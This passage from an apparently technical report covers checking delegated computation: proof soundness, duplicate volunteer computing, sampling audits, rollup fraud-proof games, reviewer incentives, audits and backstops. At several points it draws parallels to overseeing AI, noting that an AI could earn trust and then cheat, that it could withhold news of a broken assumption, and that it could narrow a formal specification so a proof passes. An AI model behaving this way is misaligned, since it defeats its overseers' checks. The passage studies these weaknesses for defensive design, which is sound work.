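| Mid-2026 | 100 bits | 600 KB | Document how proofs are combined |
| End of 2026 | 128 bits | under 300 KB | Formally prove that combining them is sound |

Requiring "provable" security rules out reliance on the disputed conjectures, though the systems still depend on their hash functions. Because all teams use the same calculator, none can choose the assumptions that give its own system the highest figure. The size limits prevent developers from meeting the security target simply by adding reads.

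Sun's four-card test in July 2026 reached the mid-year level of 100 bits of security, but proof size was an obstacle for some teams. In a16z crypto's comparison, the largest quantum-resistant proofs were at least twice the year-end size limit.

### Provers that get better at mathematics

In the earlier sum-check example, a false total passed with probability at most 3/97. That bound holds whether the prover is a student or one of the AI systems that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. A system with computational soundness has no bound that holds for every prover, because its security depends on what the prover is unable to do.

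In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) note that deployed proof systems rest on unproven assumptions, from standard ones about hash functions to riskier ones chosen for efficiency. Because AI now threatens such assumptions, they doubt it is prudent for a weak verifier to rely on them when overseeing a stronger AI system. They propose a protocol with statistical soundness instead.

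As with the Zcash flaws, the failure of many experts to find a weakness is only weak evidence that a more capable prover would also fail. The verifier might also not find out when an assumption fails, because a dishonest prover would have no reason to report it. In December 2026 the companies that found the weaknesses reported them to the government, but the public still did not learn which algorithms were affected.

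Defenders of computational soundness can reply that larger parameters keep verifiers ahead of stronger provers with little overhead. A prover that becomes a million times faster removes only about 20 bits of security, while lengthening a hash from 256 to 384 bits adds 64. Even the rumoured attack on elliptic curves would leave P-384 with 128 bits. At 85 bits, a prover with a clever algorithm would still need computing power worth millions of dollars, which a company that controls its hardware should notice.

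A security margin works well against faster computers and against improvements whose size is known. It is weaker against a new algorithm, because nobody can say in advance how large the margin must be. Developers who moved from BN254 to BLS12-381 chose a curve that resisted the known attack, but it may offer little protection against the next one. Hash functions have a better record because they give an attacker less structure to exploit, though researchers have found collisions in MD5 and SHA-1, which were once standard.

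The most cautious one-message proof is a hash-based proof that uses a conventional hash function, a generous security margin and enough reads to avoid relying on unproven conjectures about error-correcting codes. It is the most cautious because the verifier then has to trust only one well-studied hash function and the Fiat–Shamir transform. Proofs with statistical soundness avoid both assumptions, but they normally require a live verifier who asks unpredictable questions. A company checking the work of its own AI system can often provide one.

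## Checking by duplicates, samples and disputes

A verifier can also check work without a proof by sending the same job to several machines and comparing the answers, repeating a random sample of the steps, or accepting a result unless somebody challenges it. These methods usually take far less computing than a succinct proof. They rely on assumptions about the machines or people involved, such as that two computers will not make the same mistake, whereas a succinct proof relies on the assumption that certain mathematical problems are hard.

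### Duplicate jobs in volunteer computing

BOINC is free software that lets scientists run large computations on volunteers' home computers. *BOINC* (Anderson, 2019), a paper by the software's lead developer, reports about 700,000 active devices, all anonymous and untrusted. Some return wrong results because an overclocked processor overheats or a program has a bug. Some volunteers also hacked the system to earn credit for jobs they had not done, according to *SETI@home* (2025), a paper on the BOINC project that searches for radio signals from extraterrestrials.

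The server sends each job to two unrelated computers and accepts the answer if they agree. If they disagree, it sends the job to a third computer, and continues until enough answers match or it reaches a limit. If each computer independently gets one job in 100 wrong, both will be wrong on only one job in 10,000, and the server will accept their result only if they give the same wrong answer.

It can be difficult to decide whether two answers agree, because different processors round fractions differently and two computers that both do a job correctly may return slightly different numbers. Some projects therefore accept answers that match within a set tolerance. But in many physical simulations, tiny differences grow until the results no longer resemble each other. For these, BOINC sends all copies of a job to computers with the same type of processor and operating system. Correct answers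 then match exactly, but the copies are presumably also more likely to be affected by the same hardware or software fault.

Running everything twice halves the computing power available for science. BOINC reduces this loss by counting, for each computer and program version, how many results in a row have matched a duplicate. Once the count is high enough, the server duplicates only some of that computer's jobs, and the share falls towards zero as the count grows. Anderson reports that this reduces the computing needed per result from at least two runs to close to one. In SETI@home, a computer that failed a later check lost its trusted status until it had returned a number of valid results.

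Anderson says the method keeps the error rate low even with malicious volunteers. But it is weaker against a computer that behaves well until it has earned trust. If the server duplicates one job in 100, a trusted computer that starts cheating returns 99 false results on average before the server duplicates one of its jobs. An AI system could build a good record in the same way, though this is an inference.

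### What duplicates miss

Comparing duplicate results gives no protection against a faulty program if every computer runs it. By default, BOINC computers download their programs from the project's server, so a bug can produce the same wrong answer on all of them. This suggests that asking a second AI model to repeat the first one's work has a similar weakness if both learned from much the same data.

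Volunteers can also cooperate to cheat. *The Einstein@Home search for radio pulsars and PSR J2007+2722 discovery* (2013) explains that the project accepts a result only if matching answers come from computers with different owners. If colluding volunteers control 10 percent of the computers and the server chooses pairs at random, they will hold both copies of 1 percent of the jobs and can get any answer accepted for those. Requiring three matching answers would reduce this to 0.1 percent but take 50 percent more computing. Einstein@Home required three during its first year and two after that.

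Cheats don't need to communicate if they can guess the usual answer. Almost none of the numbers tested in a prime search are prime, so a volunteer who always reports "not prime" will nearly always match an honest partner. Anderson suggests making the program return extra output that depends on its intermediate results, which a volunteer can't guess without doing the work. Similarly, a reviewer who approves everything will usually agree with an honest reviewer when most of the work is good.

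### How GIMPS stopped running every test twice

The Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search, or GIMPS, uses volunteers' computers to look for primes of the form 2^p − 1. Its main test starts with a small number and squares it repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by the candidate. The last remainder shows whether the candidate is composite or probably prime. One test can take 100 million squarings of numbers with tens of millions of digits.

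According to GIMPS, the first run of a test used to have a 1 or 2 percent chance of missing a prime. An error check by Robert Gerbicz almost eliminated hardware errors, but the project still needed a second run to guard against faulty programs and forged results. In 2020 it added proofs based on a method by the cryptographer Krzysztof Pietrzak, which made the second run unnecessary.

Four squarings modulo 97 illustrate the method. Starting from 3, they give 9, 81, 62 and 61. The prover claims that four squarings turn 3 into 61 and also supplies the middle value, 81. The verifier now has two shorter claims to check, that two squarings turn 3 into 81 and that two more turn 81 into 61. It merges them by raising the first claim's values to a random power, say 2, and multiplying them by the second claim's values. The starting values combine to 3² × 81, which is 50 modulo 97, and the final values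 combine to 81² × 61, which is 96. If both claims are true, two squarings must turn 50 into 96, because squaring a product gives the same result as multiplying the squares. They do, since 50 squares to 75 and 75 squares to 96. If the prover had claimed 60 instead of 61, the final values would have combined to 34 and the check would have failed.

Each merger halves the number of squarings left, and a hash function chooses r. *Proof Verification*, a guide to one of the programs GIMPS volunteers use, gives the remaining work as the length of the test divided by 2^N after N mergers. For a test of 100 million squarings, checking would take:

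| Method | Squarings needed to check | Share of the original test |
|---|---|---|
| Second full run | 100 million | 100% |
| Proof with 7 mergers | about 781,000 | 0.8% |
| Proof with 8 mergers | about 391,000 | 0.4% |

These figures don't include the work of merging or producing the proof, but they are consistent with GIMPS's statement that checking a proof is over 100 times faster than a second run.

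GIMPS also says that nobody can fake these proofs, which is doubtful. Hoffmann, Hubáček and colleagues (2023), who include Pietrzak, wrote that the methods then used by GIMPS and a similar project, PrimeGrid, detected only accidental errors and gave no guarantee against a dishonest prover. In the simple version above, a prover who claims −61 instead of 61 can arrange to pass for half of the possible values of r. GIMPS still got most of what it needed, because a large volunteer project suffers mainly from accidents, but its experience is not evidence that the proofs would stop a determined cheat.

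### Checking a random sample

Repeated squaring, like matrix multiplication, has a special structure that makes a short check possible. Random sampling works for any computation that divides into steps. Suppose a fraction ε of the steps are wrong. A randomly chosen step is correct with probability 1 − ε, so k independent checks all miss the errors with probability (1 − ε)^k. The chance of finding at least one error is therefore

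1 − (1 − ε)^k.

| Share of steps that are wrong | Chance that 60 checks find an error | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95.4% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 5.8% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | 0.006% | about 3 million |

A 95 percent chance of finding an error takes about 3/ε checks, regardless of the total number of steps. If 5 percent of the steps are wrong, 60 checks are enough for a thousand steps or a billion. The last row assumes that the verifier may pick the same step more than once. Without repeats, a 95 percent chance of finding a single error in exactly a million steps takes 950,000 checks, which is almost as much work as redoing the whole computation.

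A prover that cheats deliberately is also likely to make only one step wrong. The small program used earlier, which doubles a number and adds one, produces 2, 5, 11, 23 and 47. If a prover changes the 11 to 12 and then continues correctly, it gets 25 and 51. The final answer is wrong, but three of the four steps are right, because each follows from the number before it. Setty and colleagues warned that an audit will probably miss this kind of error.

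As with random challenges, the verifier must choose its sample only after the prover has committed to a record of every step.

Sampling is therefore a good way to estimate how often a careless prover makes mistakes, but it is likely to miss a rare mistake that matters. A company that reads 60 of the 10,000 customer replies an AI system wrote last month will probably notice if one in 20 is bad. If the system gave away a password in just one reply, the company has only a 0.6 percent chance of reading it.

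### Narrowing a disagreement to one step

A single wrong step is easy to find if someone else has also done the computation. In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) proposed giving the same program to several servers and questioning them whenever they disagree. The client can then always determine the right answer as long as at least one server is honest, even if all the others collude, whereas BOINC would accept any two matching answers out of three. The researchers built a prototype called Quin for ordinary Windows programs and tested it on commercial cloud services.

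Optimistic rollups settle disagreements in much the same way. An optimistic rollup posts the results of its transactions on a blockchain without a proof, and the blockchain accepts them unless somebody objects in time. *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure that the rollup Arbitrum used from 2020 and says it differs little from that of Canetti and colleagues.

Suppose a program takes a million steps. Both parties agree on the starting state, meaning everything in the machine's memory at the start, but they disagree about the final state. The defender of the posted result publishes a hash of the state after 500,000 steps. If the challenger has the same hash, the two agree up to that point and their disagreement must begin in the second half. If not, it begins in the first half. They then repeat the procedure on that half. If the first wrong step is number 700,000,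 and the defender otherwise computes correctly, the dispute goes like this:

| Round | State published after step | Do the parties agree on it? | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | Yes | 500,000 |
| 2 | 750,000 | No | 250,000 |
| 3 | 625,000 | Yes | 125,000 |
| 4 | 687,500 | Yes | 62,500 |
| 5 | 718,750 | No | 31,250 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 20 | | | 1 |

In each round, the parties agree on the state at the start of the disputed stretch and disagree on the state at the end. After about 20 rounds, only one step remains, and a referee can execute it. In a rollup, the referee is a program on the blockchain. Hacken, a security firm, says Optimism's contracts include a simple virtual processor for this purpose. Lying about the intermediate states doesn't help a dishonest party, because each lie only moves the point where the disagreement begins.

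A dispute can take fewer rounds if the defender publishes more states in each round. With 31 evenly spaced states, each round shrinks the disputed stretch by a factor of 32, so a million steps take only four rounds. The parties must be able to reproduce each other's results exactly, which is hard in disputes over neural-network runs because chips differ in how they round numbers.

This procedure still assumes that a dishonest party can't find two states with the same hash, which might let it escape detection. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), the journal version of the Quin paper, removes that assumption for computations that split well into parallel parts. Its method needs one round of questions and has statistical soundness, whereas all known one-round methods with a single server had only computational soundness. The client still has to assume that one of the servers is honest.

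### Who has to be watching

A false result stands unless at least one honest challenger redoes the work and objects. That challenger must also get its objections onto the blockchain in time and have enough money to continue until it wins.

On Arbitrum One, the company's main rollup, somebody posts a claim roughly once an hour, and others have seven days to dispute it. Users withdrawing money to Ethereum have to wait until that period ends. Arbitrum says the seven days are meant to cover the longest time an attacker could keep a challenger's messages off Ethereum before the community intervened. L2BEAT, a group that rates rollups, reports in *Optimistic rollups, the challenge period and strong censorship attacks* that it began requiring at least seven days for its "Stage 1" rating, even though people disputed where the number came from.

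*Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) gives some reason to think a week is enough time for a dispute. An honest party needs to place at most about 60 moves, and Ethereum adds about 50,000 blocks in a week. An attacker could pay most block producers to leave out the challenger's moves, but about 2 percent of producers use standard software to choose transactions, and they produce around 1,000 of those blocks. To keep a move out of one of these, the attacker would have to fill nearly the whole block with transactions that pay higher fees.

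An attacker can also try to prolong a dispute instead of winning it. In Arbitrum's original system, each party could take part in only one challenge at a time. According to Alvarez and colleagues, an attacker who put up N deposits could delay the outcome by about 2N challenge periods by having its own accounts challenge one another. Ten deposits and a one-week challenge period could block all withdrawals for about 20 weeks. Arbitrum therefore let only a fixed group of well-known organisations take part, so users had to trust that at least one member was honest.

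### Arbitrum and Optimism

Arbitrum replaced this system with BoLD on February 12, 2025, according to its launch notes. In BoLD, parties commit to the full history of the computation instead of only its final state. The history determines the correct answer to each question, so any honest party can take over from another without knowing or trusting it. Attackers also can't cause delays by deliberately losing to each other, because disputes are between histories rather than accounts. Arbitrum says BoLD settles any dispute within seven days if the honest side has enough money. A last-minute challenge can therefore delay withdrawals for a total of 14 days.

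Whoever posts a claim must deposit a bond of 3,600 ether and loses it if the claim is false. Arbitrum based the size of the bond on the harm a delay would do. In October 2024 the rollup held about $3.4 billion in assets from Ethereum. At a return of 5 percent a year, a one-week delay would have cost users about $3.27 million. The bond was then worth roughly $9 million. Further bonds of 555 and 79 ether apply as a dispute moves to smaller parts of the computation. Groups can pool their money to pay any of these bonds.

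Arbitrum set the bond amounts so that an attacker must spend $6.46 for every dollar the defenders spend. A higher ratio would be safer but would require larger bonds from everyone, and a ratio of 1,000 would require a bond of a million ether.

Optimism, another large rollup, opened its challenge system to the public on June 10, 2024, according to The Block's *OP Mainnet implements 'fault proofs' to strengthen rollup decentralization* (2024). It has allowed public challenges since then, except during a suspension that ended that September. The challenge period is seven days, according to BlockEden.xyz (2026).

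In one version of Optimism's software listed by L2BEAT, each move in a dispute requires a bond about 9.5 percent larger than the previous one, over as many as 73 levels. Zealynx, a security firm, puts the total for a full dispute at about 691 ether, which implies a first bond of about 0.08 ether and a last one of about 60. Since the two sides take turns, a defender who answers every move has to post about 9 percent more than the attacker.

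| | Arbitrum (BoLD) | Optimism |
|---|---|---|
| Bond to post a claim | 3,600 ether | about 0.08 ether |
| Further bonds in a dispute | 555 and 79 ether | up to about 691 ether in total |
| Capital needed to defend against a $100 million attack | about $15 million | about $109 million |

Honest parties get their bonds back, but they must first have the money to post them. Donno (2024) argues in *Fraud proofs war* that it is therefore too simple to assume one honest challenger is enough, because an attacker can try to win by spending until the defenders run out of money. On Optimism, a small organisation could post a claim cheaply but might need help to defend it against a rich attacker. On Arbitrum, an attacker needs several times as much money as the defenders, but taking part costs much more than on Optimism.

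These ratios are calculated from bond sizes and assumed fees, not measured in real attacks. Researchers have analysed the price of a dispute in far more detail than they have counted actual disputes. A count would be hard to interpret anyway, since a rollup might go years without a challenge because attackers know they would lose, or because nobody has tried to cheat and nobody is checking.

Base, a large rollup that began with Optimism's software, has since specified a different kind of challenge. According to its documentation, a challenger recomputes the results and, on finding a false one, can submit a succinct proof instead of answering many rounds of questions. Disputes no longer depend on who can keep paying for moves. The rollup also needs a proof only when there is a dispute, which avoids most of the prover's usual costs, but somebody must still recompute the results to notice a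 false one.

### The verifier's dilemma

If claims are always correct, checking them costs money and earns nothing. People then have a reason to stop checking, and once they stop, cheating becomes profitable. This is called the verifier's dilemma, a term that *One Node, Two Roles* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) traces to Luu and colleagues.

Suppose checking an hourly claim costs $1 and exposing a false one earns $1 million. Checking pays for itself only if more than one claim in a million is false, or about one every 114 years. If 100 people check and share the reward equally, each breaks even only if one claim in 10,000 is false, or about one every 14 months. So as cheating becomes rarer, or as more people check, each checker has less reason to continue. Arbitrum cites research that reached a similar conclusion. It found that without a payment for checking, neither everyone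 always checking nor nobody ever checking is stable, so cheating and checking each happen only some of the time.

Arbitrum's developers reply that everyone with money on the rollup has a reason to protect it, even without a reward. Its software also checks claims by default, so a company that runs a node for other purposes checks them at no extra cost. These are good reasons to expect somebody to notice a false claim, but each user can still leave the work to others, and challenging a claim costs much more than noticing it. Anchuri and colleagues, who work at the company that develops Arbitrum, estimate that running a node costs about $1 an hour. Keeping the $9.8 million bond available costs another $56 an hour in lost returns, or about $490,000 a year.

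By inference, the dilemma also applies to people who review AI work. A reviewer who has read 500 correct reports in a row has little reason to read the next one carefully, particularly if nobody can tell a careful reading from a quick one. The reviewer is then likely to miss the first false report, and this problem gets worse as the AI system becomes more reliable.

### Rewards for catching fraud

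One remedy is to give a cheat's bond to whoever exposes the fraud, though a cheat who is about to lose can then collect the reward by exposing the fraud from a second account. *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols* (Lee, Nguyen and Lee, 2025) studies when a reward can cover honest challengers' costs and still leave the cheat with a serious loss.

If only the first challenger receives the reward, the outcome depends on who decides the order. A cheat who can sell first place will always outbid honest challengers, because it pays the money to itself. If an outsider auctions first place, honest challengers bid away nearly all of their profit and cannot recover the cost of checking. A random draw is fair, but the reward must grow with the number of challengers, because each pays for checking and only one wins. If 1,000 challengers each spend $1,000 on checking,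 the reward must be at least $1 million.

Lee and colleagues recommend splitting the reward among all successful challengers, which removes the advantage of being first. The total must still cover every challenger's costs, so it also grows with the number of challengers. They also recommend destroying part of the bond, so that a cheat recovers less of it through accomplices who join the challengers. If accomplices make up nearly half of the challengers, they receive nearly half of the payout, so paying out only half of the bond ensures that the cheat loses at least three quarters of it. The model treats a dispute as a single move, so it leaves out the repeated bonds and fees of a real one.

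These rewards also do nothing in the ordinary case where nobody cheats, because there is then no bond to share.

### Payments for checking correct results

BOINC avoids the dilemma because each project sends out the duplicates itself and gives credit for every valid result, whether or not it exposes an error. A company with its own reviewers could pay them for each check. But this gives reviewers a reason to claim checks they haven't done, and, as with the prime search, a reviewer who always reports the usual answer will nearly always be right.

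Several proposals for rollups therefore require checkers to show that they did the work. *Looking for Attention* (2025) suggests testing them at random. Anchuri and colleagues compare two systems, Proof of Diligence and TRACE, in which checkers submit evidence based on the computation's intermediate values, much like BOINC's extra output. In Proof of Diligence, a checker needs only a hash of those values, and it could copy that hash from someone else. TRACE requires a proof that the checker knows the values themselves, but it could have bought them.

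Neither system can detect when one person has registered as several checkers. That person could execute the transactions once and collect a payment for each identity, so the rollup would pay for many checks but get only one.

Anchuri and colleagues calculated how many separate operators a reward can support before it becomes more profitable to register a second identity. If the total reward does not fall as identities are added, the number A has the limit

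A ≤ 1 + 2d/c,

where c is the hourly cost of running a node and d is the hourly cost of each identity. With c = $1 and d = $0.91, their estimates for TRACE on Arbitrum One, the limit is two operators. Requiring each proof to cover 16 times as many intermediate values raises the limit to 29, but each identity then costs about $14 an hour. The rollup would have to pay at least $435 an hour, or $3.8 million a year, and only $29 of each $435 would cover the cost of running the nodes. The rest would pay for proofs whose main purpose is to make false identities expensive.

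A cheaper option is to reduce the total reward when too many identities register. In one example, 30 operators with one identity each would share $90 an hour. But the same reward also allows a stable outcome in which 15 operators have two identities each and earn more. The reward also falls to zero if just two more identities join. Anchuri and colleagues used real prices for hardware and bonds, but the operators' behaviour comes from a model, so we don't yet know whether such payments would produce independent checks in practice.

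## Audits, backstops and how faults were found

Paying people to check a rollup's results does little good if the software that settles disputes or verifies proofs has a fault. Aumasson's *Zero-knowledge proofs security, in practice* lists who might find such a fault: the project's developers, developers of other projects, outside auditors, users who stumble on it, and attackers. Projects want developers or auditors to find it first. Aumasson warned that few people understood succinct proofs and even fewer could find bugs in them.

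An audit is a review by outside specialists, usually with a fixed budget and deadline. When zkSecurity audited Zcash's Orchard circuit in June 2026, two consultants had one week. They focused on the riskiest code and warned that finding nothing in an area did not mean it was free of faults. Projects also run audit contests, which invite many researchers to search the same code for a few weeks, and bug bounties, which pay for valid reports at any time.

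### What auditors had reviewed

Six systems with serious faults had very different histories of review:

| System | Earlier audits | Who found the fault | Time live | Known loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkSync Era | Circuits and verifier, March 2023 | ChainLight, a security firm | Not stated | None |
| Optimism | Safeguards only | Auditors, after launch | About two months | None |
| SP1 | Yes, including faulty code | Its developer and outside researchers | Not stated | None |
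| Starknet | Yes, before the fault existed | An AI auditor | Days before the report | None |
| Zcash Orchard | Several | Hornby, using Opus 4.8 | Four years | Cannot be ruled out |
| Aztec 2.0 | Not stated | The thief | About five years | $2.2 million |

Auditors had read the faulty code in both SP1 and Orchard and missed the problem. BlockSec cites Orchard as evidence that even extensively audited code can contain critical bugs after years of use. Wilcox and colleagues explain that Hornby found the Orchard fault after Shielded Labs, a Zcash development group, hired him in April 2026 to look for vulnerabilities before attackers did.

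Starknet is a rollup that held about $400 million in user assets. Sun (2026), in *Finding a vulnerability in Starknet’s zero-knowledge proof system with our AI auditor*, reports that Starknet's proof system left a value out of the hash that generates the challenges. Sun first wrote that zkSecurity had missed the fault in an audit. After zkSecurity objected, Sun checked the version that zkSecurity had audited in July 2025 and found that this version hashed the value. Developers introduced the fault about eleven months later while reorganising the code.

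These cases make audits look less effective than they are, because faults that auditors find before launch rarely get a public post-mortem. The cases still show that an audit's date and scope matter. zkSecurity's *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* calls a three-year-old audit "almost worthless" in most cases, even if the code has not changed, because methods of finding faults have improved so much. zkSecurity has an interest in this argument because it sells audits, but the Orchard case supports it.

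### Optimism launches before the audit

When Optimism opened its dispute game to all challengers in June 2024, outside reviewers had examined only the safeguards around it, such as the power to pause withdrawals. An audit contest for the game itself was due in July.

Zach Obront, who had helped review the safeguards, opposed the timing of the upgrade in the forum thread *[FINAL] Protocol Upgrade #7*. He put the chance of critical bugs in the game at 80 percent or more because the code was so complex. He thought the safeguards looked sound, but they would work only if monitoring software detected a false result and somebody cancelled it before the money left. The review had assumed the monitoring worked perfectly.

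Mofi, an engineer at OP Labs, which develops Optimism's software, replied that the company had audited the parts whose failure could cost users money. Mofi said a bug in the game would damage Optimism's reputation, but the safeguards would protect the funds. Mofi also argued that developers learn more about much of this software by running it than by auditing it, and that every optimistic rollup depends on somebody acting in time, because challengers have to.

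Auditors from Spearbit, Cantina and Code4rena then examined the system. The Block's *Optimism Foundation disables permissionless fraud proofs, plans hard fork following security audits* (2024) reports that the Optimism Foundation had returned it to permissioned operation by August 17. Only a proposer run by OP Labs could then post results. Mofi's *Upgrade Proposal #10* lists 12 faults from the audits that needed fixing, two rated high, three medium and seven low.

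One of the high-severity faults let an attacker defeat a correct claim by using data from the following block. The other was a missing memory check in the simple virtual processor that executes the last disputed step. In principle, a program could have overwritten its own instructions and made the referee reach the wrong answer. The auditors did not demonstrate a working attack, and OP Labs believed one was infeasible.

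Nobody had exploited any of the faults, but users had to restart their pending withdrawals. A withdrawal begun six days before the upgrade would take 13 days instead of seven.

Obront was right about the bugs, and OP Labs was right that users would not lose money. In the discussion of *Upgrade Proposal #10*, OP Labs added that the upgrade fixed three problems that all three audits had missed. The bug bounty programme or experience of running the system had exposed them. A delegate, one of the people who vote on Optimism's upgrades, replied that OP Labs could have gained the same experience after completing the audits.

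L2BEAT's governance team supported the fixes but worried that repeatedly returning to permissioned operation would damage confidence. An attacker could falsely claim that a bug makes defenders lose their bonds, and defenders might then be too afraid to post them.

The Foundation restricted the system after auditors reported faults, so the episode did not show whether the safeguards would have caught a false result and cancelled it in time during a real attack.

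### SP1 and the argument over disclosure

Succinct's zkVM, SP1, had several audits before outsiders found serious faults in it. In November 2024, LambdaClass, Aligned and 3MI Labs reported that a program could change a register that should always contain zero. LambdaClass considered this a bug in SP1 that let a malicious user prove false statements.

Succinct asked the security firm Zellic for an opinion. In *The question at hand*, Zellic concluded that only a faulty or malicious program would write to that part of memory, so the fault would lie in the program. Zellic still recommended blocking such writes, and Succinct later did so.

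The same groups then found a fault that also affected correct programs. LambdaClass's *Responsible disclosure of an exploit in Succinct's SP1 zkVM* explains that SP1 could accept a proof of part of a run as proof of the whole run, which let a prover attach a false output. The researchers produced accepted proofs that 42 is prime and that they knew the secret key to the address that received the first bitcoin reward.

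Guibas, in *SP1 Security Update*, gives Succinct's account of three faults:

| Fault | Who found it | Earlier review |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier did not check which part of the circuit some values belonged to | Succinct | Two audits, by KALOS and Cantina |
| Partial run could pass as a complete one | The three outside groups and, independently, Succinct | Audit of version 3 |
| Values missing from the hash, in the shared library Plonky3 | Lev Soukhanov and Onur Kilic | Not stated |

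The information about the version 3 audit comes from the vulnerability database GCVE. Guibas writes that the final proofs that most blockchain contracts check did include the test for a complete run. The fault affected both software that checks proofs from an earlier stage and contracts that rely on one kind of nested proof. LambdaClass agreed that later stages would reject the forgery, but pointed out that a forger could submit it before those stages.

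Succinct announced the corrected version 4 on January 22, 2025. According to Nockchain, another project in the field, a researcher known as Fede disclosed the faults publicly four days later, and Succinct published a full account the next day. Blockworks' *Succinct’s SP1 bug sparks transparency debate in ZK security* reports that Fede's team thought Succinct had communicated with too little urgency. Succinct had posted an advisory on GitHub and notified developers on Telegram. Its chief executive, Uma Roy, said other respected teams, including RISC Zero, did the same.

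The two sides also disagreed about what counted as a fault. The outside groups had described two linked bugs, and Nockchain writes that Succinct apparently did not address the second for 40 days. Guibas accepts that a program could stop before committing to its output, but thinks the programmer is responsible for preventing this.

Succinct's defenders argued that private reporting gives developers time to fix a fault before attackers learn of it. That justifies delaying publication until a fix is available, but not relying on a quiet notice afterwards, because SP1 is open source and Succinct could not know everyone who used it. Anurag Arjun of Avail, a project that used SP1, thought Succinct had fixed the fault responsibly but that disclosure needed to improve. Avail was not at risk because it accepted proofs only from Succinct's own prover.

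Succinct froze the contracts that directed proofs to its verifiers, and the outside researchers received bounties from either Succinct or Polygon. A later audit contest, in September and October 2025, found eight unique vulnerabilities in Succinct's code (Code4rena, 2025). NIST NVD's *CVE-2026-40323* (2026) describes another soundness fault, in versions 6.0.0 to 6.0.2, that let a prover turn a proof the ordinary verifier would reject into one that passed at the next stage.

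### Fuzzers and formal proofs

Fuzzers test software with large numbers of generated inputs. BEAK, the tool that alters traces on purpose, found 14 new faults in zkVMs. zkSecurity reports seven more in SP1, Pico and OpenVM, found with its own fuzzer, zkvmBlast. In those seven, the zkVM failed to prove a correct run or executed a program incorrectly. zkvmBlast also reproduced a known soundness fault in RISC Zero, but zkSecurity reports no new soundness faults.

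Even standard tests can find faults in a formally verified system. In October 2025 Succinct announced proofs in Lean that SP1 handled 62 processor instructions correctly. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) reports that SP1 passed 62 of the 64 official RISC-V tests. One failure exposed an error in a jump instruction that made the prover crash on some valid programs. The theorem for that instruction had excluded the problematic inputs by assumption.

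Alex Hicks then had an AI agent list the goal and assumptions of every theorem and judge whether they were reasonable. Gunton's final count was lower than the announcement's:

| Instructions | Announced as verified | Complete, correct proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and logic | 41 | 40 |
| Jumps, branches and related instructions | 10 | 7 |
| Memory | 11 | 4 |
| Total | 62 | 51 |

One theorem assumed that the same number was both 0 and 1. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean accepted the proof although it proved nothing about SP1. Four other theorems compared instructions that load two or four bytes with the rule for loading one. Some instructions had no theorem. A missing proof did not necessarily mean a faulty circuit, and the instruction with the contradictory theorem had worked correctly.

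After the Orchard fault, zkSecurity proved in Lean that Orchard's main circuit is sound and complete. It did not mechanically connect the Lean version to the deployed code, so the two may differ. AI models helped translate the circuit into Lean. One component was unsound for empty messages, which would have blocked its proof. The translation avoided this by allowing only non-empty messages. Orchard never uses empty messages there, so the restriction did no harm. But this suggests that an AI system that writes both a proof and its specification can get the proof accepted by narrowing the claim.

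### AI auditors and bug bounties

AI auditors have found faults that earlier reviewers missed, as well as new ones soon after developers introduced them. Given a general instruction to investigate the code, Axiom's auditor found the Starknet fault and confirmed it by forging a proof that the unmodified verifiers accepted. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) reports that zkSecurity's auditor, zkao, found a critical fault in an OpenVM library for programs that run on the zkVM. The fault did not affect the proving system.

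zkSecurity also reports seven faults in CIRCL, Cloudflare's cryptography library. The AI rated three of them high or critical that Cloudflare considered low, and it rated another medium that Cloudflare considered high. A person still has to decide which reports deserve attention.

Most of these results come from companies describing their own tools, and a list of successes does not show how many faults the tools miss. zkSecurity acknowledges that its auditors missed some faults that its staff found later. A defender has to find every fault, because an attacker needs only one.

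The reports on RISC Zero and Starknet came through bug bounties, but AI has made bounties harder to run. zkSecurity says bounty programmes now receive many duplicates and worthless AI-generated reports, and that some projects have closed their programmes. Closing a programme saves staff time but also discourages people from sending useful reports.

PeckShield counted 16 hacks across the cryptocurrency industry in January 2026 and 50 in August, according to zkSecurity, although August's losses were about half of July's. Cheaper AI tools may explain some of the increase, but the count alone cannot establish this.

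### Whom the backstops require users to trust

Operators keep backstops because they expect some faults to remain. Cantina argues that a project using proofs needs a way to switch verification off, since the project often can't detect an exploit directly. Most backstops give somebody a power that users have to trust them not to misuse.

| Backstop | Example | What users rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal delay | Optimism, seven days | Somebody notices a false result in time |
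| Power to pause or cancel | Optimism's Guardian | The Guardian acts quickly and does not block honest users |
| Power to replace the software | Optimism's Security Council and Foundation | They do not jointly install harmful code |
| Restricted proving | Starknet | The operator is honest and keeps its prover secure |
| Limit on value | Zcash's count of coins leaving a pool | Counterfeits do not leave before honest users' coins |
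| Several proof systems | Taiko | The systems do not share a fault |

Before its public dispute game, Optimism relied on an upgrade system that needed approval from both the Security Council and the Foundation, according to Blockworks' *Optimism’s permissionless fault-proof system is now on OP Sepolia*. The rollup ZKsync also has a Security Council and a group called the Guardians. In a review of ZKsync's governance software, OpenZeppelin (2024) notes that both groups must use their emergency powers as intended and keep their keys safe. It also warns that a regular upgrade can be delayed by only one day, which gives users who distrust the upgrade little time to leave.

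Zcash's limit on value needs no such group, because the software prevents more coins from leaving a pool than entered it. Wilcox and colleagues want to move Orchard's coins to a new pool under the same kind of limit. This would cap the total loss if counterfeits exist, but the last people to move their coins could find that no genuine ones remained.

By inference, a delay is the easiest of these measures to copy for AI work. A company can hold AI-written code for a week before using it and let reviewers cancel it. Restricting who may submit proofs would not help if the AI system is the prover the company distrusts.

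### Do backstops defeat the purpose?

A delegate in the *Upgrade Proposal #10* discussion argued that frequent use of a council undermines the point of a proof system. While the proofs work, only slightly more than a quarter of the council needs to be honest, because those members can block an abuse of its powers. If the proofs fail, more than three quarters have to intervene. Optimism's council had 13 members and needed ten to agree, so the thresholds were four and ten. Obront worried that an attacker could keep four members offline until a withdrawal went through, although he believed the Foundation could also intervene.

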